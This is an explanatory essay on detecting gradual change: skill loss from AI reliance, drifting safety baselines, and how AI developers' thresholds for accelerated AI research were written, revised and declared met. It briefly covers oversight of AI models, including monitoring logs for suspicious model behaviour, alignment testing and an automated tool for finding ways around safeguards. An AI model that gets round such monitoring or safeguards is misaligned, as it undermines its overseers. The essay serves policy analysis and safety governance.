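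*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) proposes indicators for society as a whole. For the economy, it suggests tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and labour's share of national income. For culture, it suggests tracking how much of the most widely consumed content comes from AI. For politics, it suggests tracking AI's role in making policy and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it.

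Most of these indicators would show how much influence people have handed over, but not whether they could take it back. Each needs to be paired with a measure of how well people can do the same work without AI. For a finance ministry that drafts its budget with AI, this could be whether the staff could still produce a sound budget without it, and how many extra weeks that would take.

### A minimum design

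An organisation can learn most of what it needs from four measures, if it starts early enough.

The first reference point is a test of how well staff perform without AI, taken before anyone adopts it. The test takes a few days of staff time, and no later test can replace it. To rule out other causes of a decline, an organisation also needs a comparison group that doesn't use AI. If unaided scores at a clinic fell from 70 to 60, while those of similar staff who had never used AI fell from 70 to 68, AI would account for about 8 of the 10 points.

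The comparison group has the greater drawback, because its members miss the benefits of AI. If a second clinic read 100 scans a week and the system would add 10 correct readings per 100, waiting six months to adopt it would lead to about 260 avoidable errors. That may be acceptable while nobody knows whether the system works, but it is hard to defend once they know it does. The best time to use a comparison group is therefore during a staggered introduction, when some sites have to wait for the equipment anyway.

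Repeated unaided tests show whether skill is declining. If p is the old score and q the new one, both as proportions, then the number of scans needed in each round is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, the clinic needs about 350 scans per round, which take about 29 hours of staff time at five minutes a scan. Detecting a fall to 65 percent takes nearly 1,400 scans, or about 115 hours. The staff can share the work, but if their skill varies widely, the clinic needs more scans. The clinic can use old scans with known outcomes, which puts no patients at risk, as long as the staff haven't seen them before.

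An easier method is to have staff record their own answer before they see the AI's. The clinic can then measure unaided performance during ordinary work, and patients still benefit from the AI. But people may try less hard when they know help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. The clinic should therefore keep some tests without any AI support.

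Evaluators also need to separate results by cohort, meaning by when people learned the work and when they began using AI. Suppose a clinic has ten doctors who each read 70 percent of scans correctly without AI. Five retire, and their replacements, who trained with AI, score 50 percent without it. The average falls to 60 percent even though no individual has become worse. Reversing this decline requires changing how newcomers train, since practice sessions for the veterans would not help. Separating cohorts makes each group smaller, so the clinic has to test more people or accept wider margins of error.

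Some evidence suggests that newcomers are at particular risk. Scientific American describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) distinguishes between handing over a skill someone has mastered and one they are still learning. It proposes tracking how unaided performance changes among people aged 18 to 25, but presents the idea that AI displaces learning as a hypothesis that needs testing.

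Finally, withdrawal drills show whether the organisation as a whole can cope without AI. Doctors who read scans well alone may still face a queue they can't clear, or find that nobody knows where the old forms are. Switching off AI for live patients would mean 30 fewer correct readings per 100 scans, so the clinic should run most drills on old cases or have a second team check the results with AI. Drills should also last long enough that people can't postpone the difficult work until they end, as some of the diary-keepers in South Korea did. The clinic should count the backlog at the end and measure how long staff take to return to an acceptable level.

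### When reliance makes sense

If a tool is dependable, people can reasonably stop practising what it does and spend the time on something else. Few people worry, for example, that accountants have become slower at long division. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation. Doctors who trust AI to spot polyps might concentrate on getting a complete view of the bowel. In the same exchange, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. Oh and colleagues similarly interpret their diary-keepers' difficulties as signs of adaptation rather than lost skill, though they had no earlier tests that could distinguish the two.

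A simple calculation supports the objection. Let f be the share of the time that AI is unavailable, and A the score with AI. Relying on it gives a better average result than never having adopted it if

(1 − f)A + fU₁ > U₀, or f < (A − U₀) / (A − U₁)

For the clinic, with scores of 90, 70 and 60, the limit is 20/30, so it is better off with AI unless the system is down more than two-thirds of the time. If ordinary outages take the system down 1 percent of the time, keeping everyone's unaided score at 70 would prevent only one wrong reading in a thousand, which would not justify much practice.

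The same calculation can also show that a completely dependable tool leaves its users worse off. In the Polish figures, detection with AI was lower than detection before adoption, so the condition fails even if the system never goes down. Because the confidence interval includes no change, this is a reason to repeat the study rather than to remove the AI.

The average also leaves out rare events. A company may withdraw a model permanently, or an outage may hit every hospital in a region at once, so that none can send patients to another. To judge these risks, an organisation needs to compare its recovery time with the longest interruption it could survive, and its unaided performance with the minimum it considers safe, which may be well below the old level. For example, a fall from 70 to 60 correct readings in 100 is acceptable for a clinic that needs 55 to get through an emergency, but not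 for one that needs 65.

If doctors are reallocating their attention to better uses, something else about their work should improve. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, so they couldn't check for one obvious change in how the doctors worked. A hospital that hopes its staff are reallocating their skills should name the tasks it expects to improve and measure performance on them before adopting AI.

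The most important skill to preserve may be the ability to notice when AI is wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues agree that reallocation becomes unsafe when people can no longer cope if automation is absent, degraded or misleading, and they recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. An audit should also include deliberate mistakes. For example, a clinic could put incorrect AI marks on 50 old scans and count how many its staff correct. If they catch 40 in the first year and 25 in the third, they have become worse at supervising the system, even if their results on ordinary scans have improved.

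## Writing decision thresholds that refer to a fixed date

Tests like these can show a clinic that its staff have become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, but not how much worse is too much. An organisation can decide that in advance by setting a threshold. Thresholds for new products usually require each product to be no worse than the last one, so the baseline moves with each release.

### How small allowances add up

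Suppose a company may release a model as long as it is at most 5 percent less safe than the one before, on some agreed measure of safety. If every release uses the whole allowance, the safety of the nth release, as a share of the original level, is

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ

After ten releases that is 60 percent, although all ten passed. If the company had compared each model with the first one, none could have passed with less than 95 percent.

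The 60 percent is the worst result the rule permits, and in practice some releases would be safer than the last. But safety can also decline gradually under a rule with no written allowance, because a test can miss small losses of safety just as it can miss small gains in capability. Ten undetected falls of 2 percentage points each would lower the share of dangerous situations that models handle safely from 90 to 70 percent.

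Medical researchers have the same problem with non-inferiority trials. When a good drug exists, it is often unethical to give seriously ill patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug passes if the results rule out that it is worse by more than a set margin. Suppose that 50 in 100 patients would recover from a disease untreated, an antibiotic cures 80, and the margin is 10. A successor that cures 74 can pass if the trial is large enough. If the next trial uses that successor as its comparison, a drug that cures 68 can pass, and the fifth successor might cure 50, which is no better than no treatment. Statisticians call this biocreep. To prevent it, they compare each new drug with the original or the best available one, and set the margin as a fraction of the benefit the original drug showed over a placebo.

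US law allows similar chains for medical devices. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may itself have been cleared this way. This saves years of trials for small improvements. But DePuy's ASR XL, an all-metal hip joint, reached American patients by this route without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. Recalling a device also doesn't remove later devices that were cleared by comparison with it. Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a treatment for incontinence, in 1999, but one such device stayed on sale.

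Boeing also benefited from having a new aircraft compared with an older one. Barkett and colleagues recount that modifying the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft let Boeing certify the 737 MAX as a variant and spare airlines costly simulator training. During development, Boeing repeatedly gave more authority to a minor piece of flight-control software. Each change was assessed as acceptable, but the software went on to cause two fatal crashes.

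### Europe's safe reference models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It lets a company skip some work on a particular risk, such as bringing in outside evaluators, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model".

To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. It must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, and the company must not know of anything else about the model that would increase the risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment.

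On a natural reading, a newer model can become the reference only by passing the full assessment itself. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it resembled a reference model wouldn't qualify, which rules out the chains of comparisons that 510(k) allows. However, companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk in the assessment, so if the criteria loosen over the years, later reference models may be less safe than earlier ones.

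The condition about benchmarks has a weakness too. It should exclude the most capable new models, because they usually score higher than their predecessors. But on a saturated benchmark, a much more capable model can get the same score as the reference model.

### Two thresholds for AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI, new dangers could arrive faster than anyone can prepare.

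The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses 2024 as a baseline. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain this for several months.

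The High level requires a measure of how much researchers got done in 2024, which can no longer be observed directly. OpenAI would have to reconstruct it from old project records, or have people repeat 2024 tasks without AI, if they still can. The Critical level requires only release dates and test results, which are easier to find, and an agreed definition of a generation.

Anthropic's threshold used to name years as well. In February 2026 it referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", according to Anthropic's clarification of the wording that April. The version in force since July, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), names no years and can be met in either of two ways. Anthropic's models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Or the company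 might "observe or expect" that AI capabilities as a whole are improving at double the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The earlier rate is now the higher of two figures: the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The first is an estimate of something that didn't happen. The second is observed, but it depends on a judgment about when AI's help became significant. Suppose a capability index rose 10 points a year until 2025 and then 14. If Anthropic attributes the faster pace to more computing power and it lasts three generations, a doubling means 28 points a year. If Anthropic decides that AI was already helping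 significantly, a doubling means 20.

The choice of baseline can matter more than any later change. For example, METR's time horizons are now growing 1.8 times as fast as their average rate since 2019, but only 1.2 times as fast as their average rate since 2023.

### Doubling progress takes far more than doubling output

Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so models improve as if they had 9 times the computing power. At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years of progress, equivalent to 81 times the computing power.

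Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that this would require research on algorithms to go three times as fast. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which takes three threefold improvements in a year instead of one. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, then

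research speed = √(work × experiments)

Without extra computing power for experiments, tripling research speed takes 9 (3²) times as much work. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, but suggests the figure is about 10 by now because the easiest discoveries come first. The model is very simple, but its result is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally reported. A company could therefore pass a threshold for researchers' output long before it passed one for overall progress.

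Staff reports are a poor way to measure either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey on AI use gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly objects that such surveys mostly capture impressions and don't clearly correspond to any particular kind of speed-up.

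### The test of November 2026

METR sent a small team to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main calculation, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

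R = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR estimated R at 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

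The estimate also depends on counting models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. Outsiders who follow only released models may therefore notice a change of pace months late.

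METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised it to 1.72 times. That would not meet a threshold that required AI alone to double the pace, but Anthropic's threshold requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

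Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate, since revealing methods for faster AI research could make the danger worse. But Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI, a judgment the threshold specifically requires. METR also cautioned that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

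In August, Anthropic's public risk report had already given readers an accurate but incomplete picture. It put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, when "about 2" would have been more informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

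METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. After reading the public assessment in November, Cotra thought that Anthropic had crossed it.

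Anthropic announced its decision in a document for investors because it was preparing to sell shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions of that document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one concerned the direction of the whole company.

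Companies have good reason to act on expectations, because measurements can come late. METR measured a change of pace that began in October 2025 and published the result in November 2026. If the pace really had doubled, a company that waited for such a measurement would have seen two years' worth of progress at the old pace before acting. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR listed forecasts for future models among the things it couldn't discuss, and Anthropic didn't specify which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

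Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. The two findings are compatible because they concern different companies and measures. DeepMind's progress could also have stayed steady because AI made up for discoveries getting harder. Anthropic considered that possibility in July and decided that steady progress would not meet its threshold, however much AI contributed.

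### What meeting the threshold changed

Under its policy, Anthropic plans at this level to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings subject to outside review.

Some of this was already under way. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of safety goals the company has completed or changed, reports that an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic had also built prototypes for two security projects. But in October it stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution it publishes for its models, because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews were missing. Awkwardly,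 three weeks later it met a threshold at which it plans to look for training data that conflicts with the constitution, though routine logging may catch the same problems.

No pause followed automatically. Under the current policy, Anthropic must delay development to contain the risk if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must also delay if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. Either condition would be hard to establish with several companies so close together. Some duties under the policy, including compulsory outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, apply when a model has crossed the threshold. It is unclear what happens when only the company's expected progress has crossed it.

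Anthropic wrote in the 10 November filing that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### How the threshold changed as models approached it

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It introduced the threshold for AI research in the second version and has reworded it four times.

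| In force from | What would meet the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, but explicitly of overall capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
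| July 2026 | An actual doubling of the pace, so steady progress doesn't count even if it would have slowed without AI |

Anthropic also changed the consequences of reaching a threshold. An earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough from the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to stop training a sufficiently capable model unless it could be certain of safety. One executive argued that such promises made no sense if competitors were "blazing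 ahead".

OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

### Drift or learning?

Normalization of deviance means gradually coming to accept warning signs as normal. Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind it: production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, past success looks like proof of safety, information fails to reach people who could act on it, and outside overseers lose their independence.

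Anthropic's history offers some evidence for each. It weakened the pause, citing competitors, soon after its models became hard to clear. In 2024, after finishing some tests three days late, it extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its next security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that standard had to stop. The public report of August 2026 was more reassuring than the private one. The company also writes the threshold, measures its own progress and decides whether it has crossed. Barkett and colleagues compare this arrangement with Boeing employees doing much of the Federal Aviation Administration's certification work.

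Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and several of the reasons are good. It extended the interval because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. The first policy came out when nobody knew how to measure these dangers, and a threshold in the wrong place should be moved. The April wording removed a real ambiguity. Other revisions made the policy stricter. For example, one let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, demand outside reviews. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies in effect that people still relied on the promises when making important decisions.

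Anthropic tightened the definition in July and still declared the threshold met in November. A company simply changing the definition to avoid the threshold would have found a reason not to declare it met. Anthropic's openness is weaker evidence, since NASA's engineers had also openly documented the damage to *Challenger*'s seals. Securities law may have encouraged Anthropic's candour, because investors can sue over misleading omissions.

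The rewording looks mostly like learning. Dropping the pause was a concession to competition, but it isn't really normalization of deviance either, because Anthropic did it deliberately and explained why. The risk of normalization is greater now, because if the company meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration and little visibly changes, people inside and outside it may treat the next threshold as a formality.

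### Drafting a threshold that stays put

A company should write the dates of the baseline into the threshold and keep the data from that period. People can disagree about what counts as "the fastest progress without significant AI help", so it is clearer to write "the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025". The dates needn't be perfect, because the company can add a second baseline if it later finds a better period.

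A threshold should also define its measure precisely, including which version of the index it uses and whether unreleased models count. Because the Epoch index changes when new results arrive, testers should calculate the old and new rates from the same version.

The wording should also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the margins around METR's estimate stayed the same in proportion, the central figure would have to reach about 2.5 before anyone could be confident that the pace had doubled, and fall below about 1.4 before anyone could be confident that it hadn't. In between, the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof. Before the *Challenger* launch, that burden had shifted to those who wanted to stop it. Requiring the company to show that it is below the threshold gives it a reason to measure precisely, while the opposite rule rewards vague measurements. Putting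 the burden on the company will cause some false alarms, so the first response should be one that does the company little harm if it proves unnecessary, such as an outside review.

The people racing to release the next model should not control changes to the thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A stronger rule would require an outside reviewer to publish an opinion on each change and would keep the old wording in force for any model already in testing.

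Companies will still need to revise their thresholds, and when they do, they should publish results under both the old and new wording, much as ecologists report readings from both instruments when they replace one. Anthropic's archive of past goals is a good start because it preserves the original wording, the target dates and the reasons for changes. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for supervising robots, adds two useful safeguards: raw records cannot be altered even when the baseline changes, and any confirmed failure that prompted the change must be included in the new test.

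A threshold drafted along these lines might read as follows:

> We will commission an outside review within 30 days if our best model, released or not, has improved at least twice as fast over the past twelve months as our best models did from March 2024 to October 2025. We will measure this on the November 2026 edition of our capability index, and treat the threshold as met unless the whole 95 percent interval for the ratio lies below 2. Only the board may change this wording, and only after an outside reviewer has published an opinion on the change. For two years after any change, we will publish results under both versions.

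METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have met this threshold without anyone having to forecast the next model.

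## Presenting long-term change so that people act on it

Most decisions about AI are not tied to a written threshold. Voters, managers and ministers act when a change seems large enough to matter, and a gradual rise on a chart may not seem large enough. Climate researchers have tested whether people take a slow change more seriously when they see it presented differently.

### A lake that stops freezing

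Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze solid in winter, but its ice is now rarely thick enough for skating. As a student, Grace Liu pieced together the lake's history from newspaper archives and interviews. She told Grist that residents had noticed the loss of skating but hadn't necessarily connected it with climate change.

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested the idea on 799 people. They described a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating, then showed each participant one of two charts, chosen at random. One chart plotted the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other showed only whether the town's lake froze each year. They generated the data so that the trend was equally strong in both.

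Participants then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10. According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, the average was 7.5 for those who saw the lake chart and 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. With real records from five lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although they had seen no temperature data.

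Liu and colleagues report the size of the effect as Cohen's d, which is

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. People who saw the lake chart gave ratings that were, on average, 0.40 standard deviations higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the lake chart will give the higher rating about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the charts made no difference. The effect is clear, but the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal.

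The proposed explanation is that people see a sudden break in the lake chart. In a follow-up experiment, 73 percent of those who saw the lake chart thought the pattern had changed, compared with 56 percent of those who saw the temperature chart. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of the change. In both groups, people who saw a break rated the impact higher, though this doesn't prove that the break caused the higher rating. The charts also differed in subject, and losing a skating tradition may be sadder than having a warmer winter. The team's paper, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, acknowledges that emotion and ease of reading could have contributed to the difference.

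### Is the break real?

One objection to the chart is that it persuades people by suggesting something false. Jennifer Marlon, a climate communication researcher at Yale, told Grist that yes-or-no charts can convey urgency but usually lose some of the data's complexity. Rachit Dubey, one of Liu's co-authors, responded to the concern about deception by saying that "we are literally showing them the same trend". The effect also persisted when the team drew a trend line through the temperatures.

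A simple model shows when the objection holds. Suppose the lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below F. If T is the temperature to expect that year and s is the usual variation between winters, then

chance of freezing = Φ((F − T) / s)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Let winters warm steadily by 3°C over 80 years, with F halfway between the first and last expected temperatures. If s is 1.5°C, the chance of freezing drifts from 84 percent to 16 percent, and anyone who sees a break is mistaken. If s is only 0.3°C, the chance falls from 90 to 10 percent within about 20 years. The skaters then really do lose their lake quite quickly, even though the warming never speeds up.

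The yes-or-no chart therefore fairly shows what happened to the lake, but it poorly conveys the pace of warming. Printing the temperatures underneath would let readers see both.

### From a striking chart to a decision

Dubey thinks the same psychology explains the popularity of warming stripes, a row of coloured bars that turn from blue to red as the world warms. *Know Your Stripes?* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the stripes on 315 British adults. Seeing them did not significantly change how dangerous people thought climate change was. When asked to divide government money between health, crime and the environment, people gave the environment about 28 percent whether or not they had seen the stripes.

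Those who saw the stripes were, if anything, less willing to cut their own emissions, at 5.7 out of 10 against 6.2. That result is shaky because it appeared only when the researchers combined the groups that saw two different colour schemes. The stripes also have many shades, so the study didn't directly test yes-or-no charts. But it shows that a popular, striking picture can leave people's choices unchanged.

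It can also leave them misinformed. The world has warmed by about 1.1°C since the late nineteenth century. Among people who had never seen the stripes before the study, the group without them guessed 5.9°C, and the group looking at them guessed 7.5°C. Dawson and colleagues suspect that this effect occurs only on a first viewing. In a second experiment, adding dates and temperatures to the stripes made people's estimates more accurate, and they preferred the labelled version.

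The lake experiments measured people's impressions but not whether they acted, and it is unclear how long the impressions last. Dubey hopes that seeing such charts often would keep climate change in people's minds, but the study of tweets about the weather suggests that people might get used to the charts as well.

### Paying for a reef

Researchers can also study whether people who know about past losses make different choices. For *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation* (2018), McClenachan, who measured the Key West trophy fish, and her colleagues asked 422 residents of Okinawa, Japan, how the local coral reefs had changed over ten years. Respondents then chose between possible futures, with and without a protected area, each with a price. The researchers used these choices to calculate what people would pay for a protected area that increased coral and fish by 30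 percent and reduced coastal development by 30 percent.

Respondents who thought the reef had declined said they would pay $256.80 a year, compared with $102.50 for the rest. But the study gave respondents no new information about the past, and people who love the reef may both watch it more closely and be willing to pay more for it. The details fit this explanation quite well, since most of the difference came from a general wish for a protected area rather than from the particular benefits on offer. The payments were also hypothetical. A better test would show a random half of the respondents old photographs of the reef before asking them to choose.

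The bird survey by Jones and colleagues, which linked shifted baselines to views on which species need help, likewise compared 330 people who already held different beliefs. McClenachan and Neal cite evidence closer to real decisions. They report that planners set higher targets for fisheries and for the recovery of endangered species when they consult historical data, though higher targets may not lead to action.

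### Fifteen years of watching a bat disappear

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a tiny bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. It was common until the mid-1980s. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) describes its decline. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 found markedly fewer bats, and intensive monitoring began in 2004. By 2006 researchers knew that numbers had fallen more than 80 percent since 1994, and the government moved the bat into its most serious threat category.

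Australian government papers give estimates of 500 to 1,000 bats in early 2007 and possibly fewer than 20 in January 2009. If both figures were right, the population shrank by at least four-fifths a year. The bat specialist Lindy Lumsden recommended capturing the survivors at once and breeding them in captivity for ten years, at a cost of $4.9 million.

When the government asked its scientific committee for advice, members raised reasonable concerns that nobody knew why the bats were dying, that capturing them was risky, and that the money might do more good spent on the island's wildlife as a whole. But the committee's chair proposed that a new expert group should begin with "the establishment of rigorous monitoring", almost 15 years after the first survey found the bats in low numbers. The minister favoured practising on a similar species first. The government finally agreed to a rescue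 on 1 July 2009. By August searchers could find only one bat, which they failed to catch, and its last recorded call came on 26 August.

Martin and colleagues count a delay of at least three years, starting from 2006, when the committee raised captive breeding. Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues (2017), in *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings*, date the researchers' appeal for captive breeding to 2008 and the formal request to January 2009, which makes the delay about six months. The 2006 minutes help to explain the disagreement, since they list captive breeding among the radical steps that might become necessary but give priority to finding the cause of the decline.

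More data on the bat's numbers would hardly have helped. The recovery plan set out what to monitor but included no emergency response if the decline continued, because its writers assumed that their measures would work. The people who knew most about the bat had no authority to act, and no law made anyone accountable for its extinction. Woinarski, who had sat on the scientific committee in 2009, and his co-authors also blame the committee for endorsing a plan without an emergency response.

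Martin and colleagues contrast the bat with the orange-bellied parrot, which had had a recovery team since 1983. In March 2010 the team concluded that the parrot would be extinct in the wild within three to five years, began capturing young birds within a day, and had government support within weeks. The comparison is slightly generous to the team, because it already had about 170 parrots in captivity and years of experience breeding them, and because a colourful parrot attracts more sympathy than a tiny bat.

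Martin and colleagues accept that it might have been right to let the bat go extinct and spend the money on other species, but they found no sign that anyone had decided to do this.

### Listing what no model could do

The closest AI counterpart to the lake chart is a list, written on a fixed date, of tasks that no model could do at the time. Testers then add the date a model first did each task. A reader can see at a glance what has changed.

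Such a list can also show a jump that matters in practice. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising a model's reliability on each step from 90 to 99 percent increases its chance of finishing the job from 12 to 82 percent. A modest improvement at each step can therefore let the user hand over the whole job.

The date of the first success needs a careful definition. A model with a 2 percent chance of doing a task will probably succeed at least once in 50 attempts, and its developer may publish only that attempt. Testers could record a second date, when a model first succeeds in at least eight attempts out of ten. A model with a 50 percent success rate would pass that test about 5 percent of the time, while one with a 90 percent success rate would pass 93 percent of the time.

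Testers should also choose the tasks in advance and leave the unfinished ones on the list, because someone who writes the list afterwards will tend to remember the impressive successes. They could start with a set of 12 challenges from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023) describes challenges ranging from making a phone call to modifying a language model to make it more powerful.

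### The same request, years apart

In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey praises a set of maps showing Arctic sea ice in 1980, 2000 and 2019. Giving the same request to old and new AI models produces a similar series of snapshots. In *Change blindness* (2024), the writer Ethan Mollick repeated requests from the previous 21 months, including one for a picture of an otter using wifi on a plane and one for a six-line poem about a haircut in which every word begins with S. For the poem, GPT-3 had produced nonsense that broke the rule, whereas Claude 3.5 succeeded.

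These comparisons are vivid and readers can follow them without knowing statistics, but a writer can easily choose a flattering example. The haircut challenge comes from a short story whose translator had already solved it in print, so a model could have learned from the answer. Mollick also had to shorten a request for a song because the newer program wouldn't accept all of it.

An easy request, like a saturated benchmark, can stop showing progress once models handle it well. OpenAI has published the answers that models released between 2018 and 2025 gave to 14 requests. One request asked what the model would say to a future model. GPT-1 produced a fragment of confused dialogue, GPT-4 gave a stiff list of topics, and GPT-5 gave a friendlier set of questions. A reader could reasonably prefer either of the last two answers, although GPT-5 scores 24 points higher on Epoch's index. To show the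 later progress, testers should include requests that GPT-4 failed. They should also run each request several times and publish every answer, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one lucky result.

### Printing the whole series

A third format shows each new result alongside all earlier ones. A news story reporting GPT-5 Pro's 0.3-point gain over GPT-5 on Epoch's index could also give its 24-point gain over the GPT-4 of March 2023, and print the chart.

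Epoch AI did something similar when GPT-5 disappointed people. It calculated that the time horizon had grown 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the second period was a few months shorter, so the time horizon doubled roughly every six months in both.

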